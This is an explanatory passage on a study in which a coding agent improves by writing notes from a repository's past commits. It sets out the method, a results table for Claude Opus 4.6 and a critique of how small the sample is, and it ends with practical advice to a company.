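An agent can also learn about a project without any change to its weights. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Commit*, had an agent write notes about a repository by practicing on its history:

1. The agent receives a description of an old change and the code from just before it, and tries to make the change.
2. It then sees what the project's programmers actually did.
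3. It compares the two versions and updates its notes, for example by recording that the project already has a function for a certain job.
4. When a new task arrives, the agent receives the notes along with the task.

At the accounting company, the agent might write its own code to look up a customer's balance, then discover that the programmers had used `open_ledger`. It would note that it should use that function next time.

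Li and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on one internal repository. The agent practiced on 24 commits and then attempted seven later ones. It took notes during practice, either working through the commits in sequence or processing them in parallel and merging the notes. For each later commit, it used notes from all the practice commits or only from those in the same category, such as testing.

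In the table, file overlap is the Jaccard index between the files the agent changed and those the programmers changed. Excess length is how much longer the agent's change was than the programmers'. Each cell gives the result with notes, then without.

| How the agent made its notes | File overlap | Steps per task | Excess length |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, all commits | 80% / 61% | 56.8 / 71.9 | 69% / 159% |
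| In parallel, same category | 80% / 68% | 62.7 / 62.7 | 62% / 88% |
| In parallel, all commits | 81% / 72% | 67.7 / 68.3 | 80% / 106% |
| In sequence, same category | 71% / 71% | 75.0 / 76.4 | 122% / 113% |

The notes seem to have helped the agent find the right files and avoid writing unnecessary code. Averaged over the four rows, file overlap was 78% with notes and 68% without. But the agent without notes did the same seven tasks in every row, and its overlap still ranged from 61% to 72%. That spread can only be chance, and it is as large as most of the gains. In one task, the agent with notes chose exactly the right file, while the agent without them changed an unrelated module. With only seven tasks, one such case moves the average by 14 points.

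The notes did not clearly improve style, although local conventions were one of the main reasons for writing them. Two language models judged the changes. In the one setting with a detailed breakdown, they preferred the style of the agent without notes in 38% of comparisons and the agent with notes in 27%, with the rest tied. Li and colleagues don't report how many changes passed the project's tests, so their results can't be compared with a resolve rate.

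Notes still have practical advantages over training. A company can use them with a commercial model that it can't retrain, a programmer can read and correct them, and the agent can revise them after each commit. However, they take up space in every request. The accounting company can try the method with a few dozen well-reviewed commits, whereas the Django specialist needed 8,000 trajectories. The company should keep its newest commits for testing and run the agent several times with and without notes, because the scores from a single run of each could easily differ by 10 points by chance.
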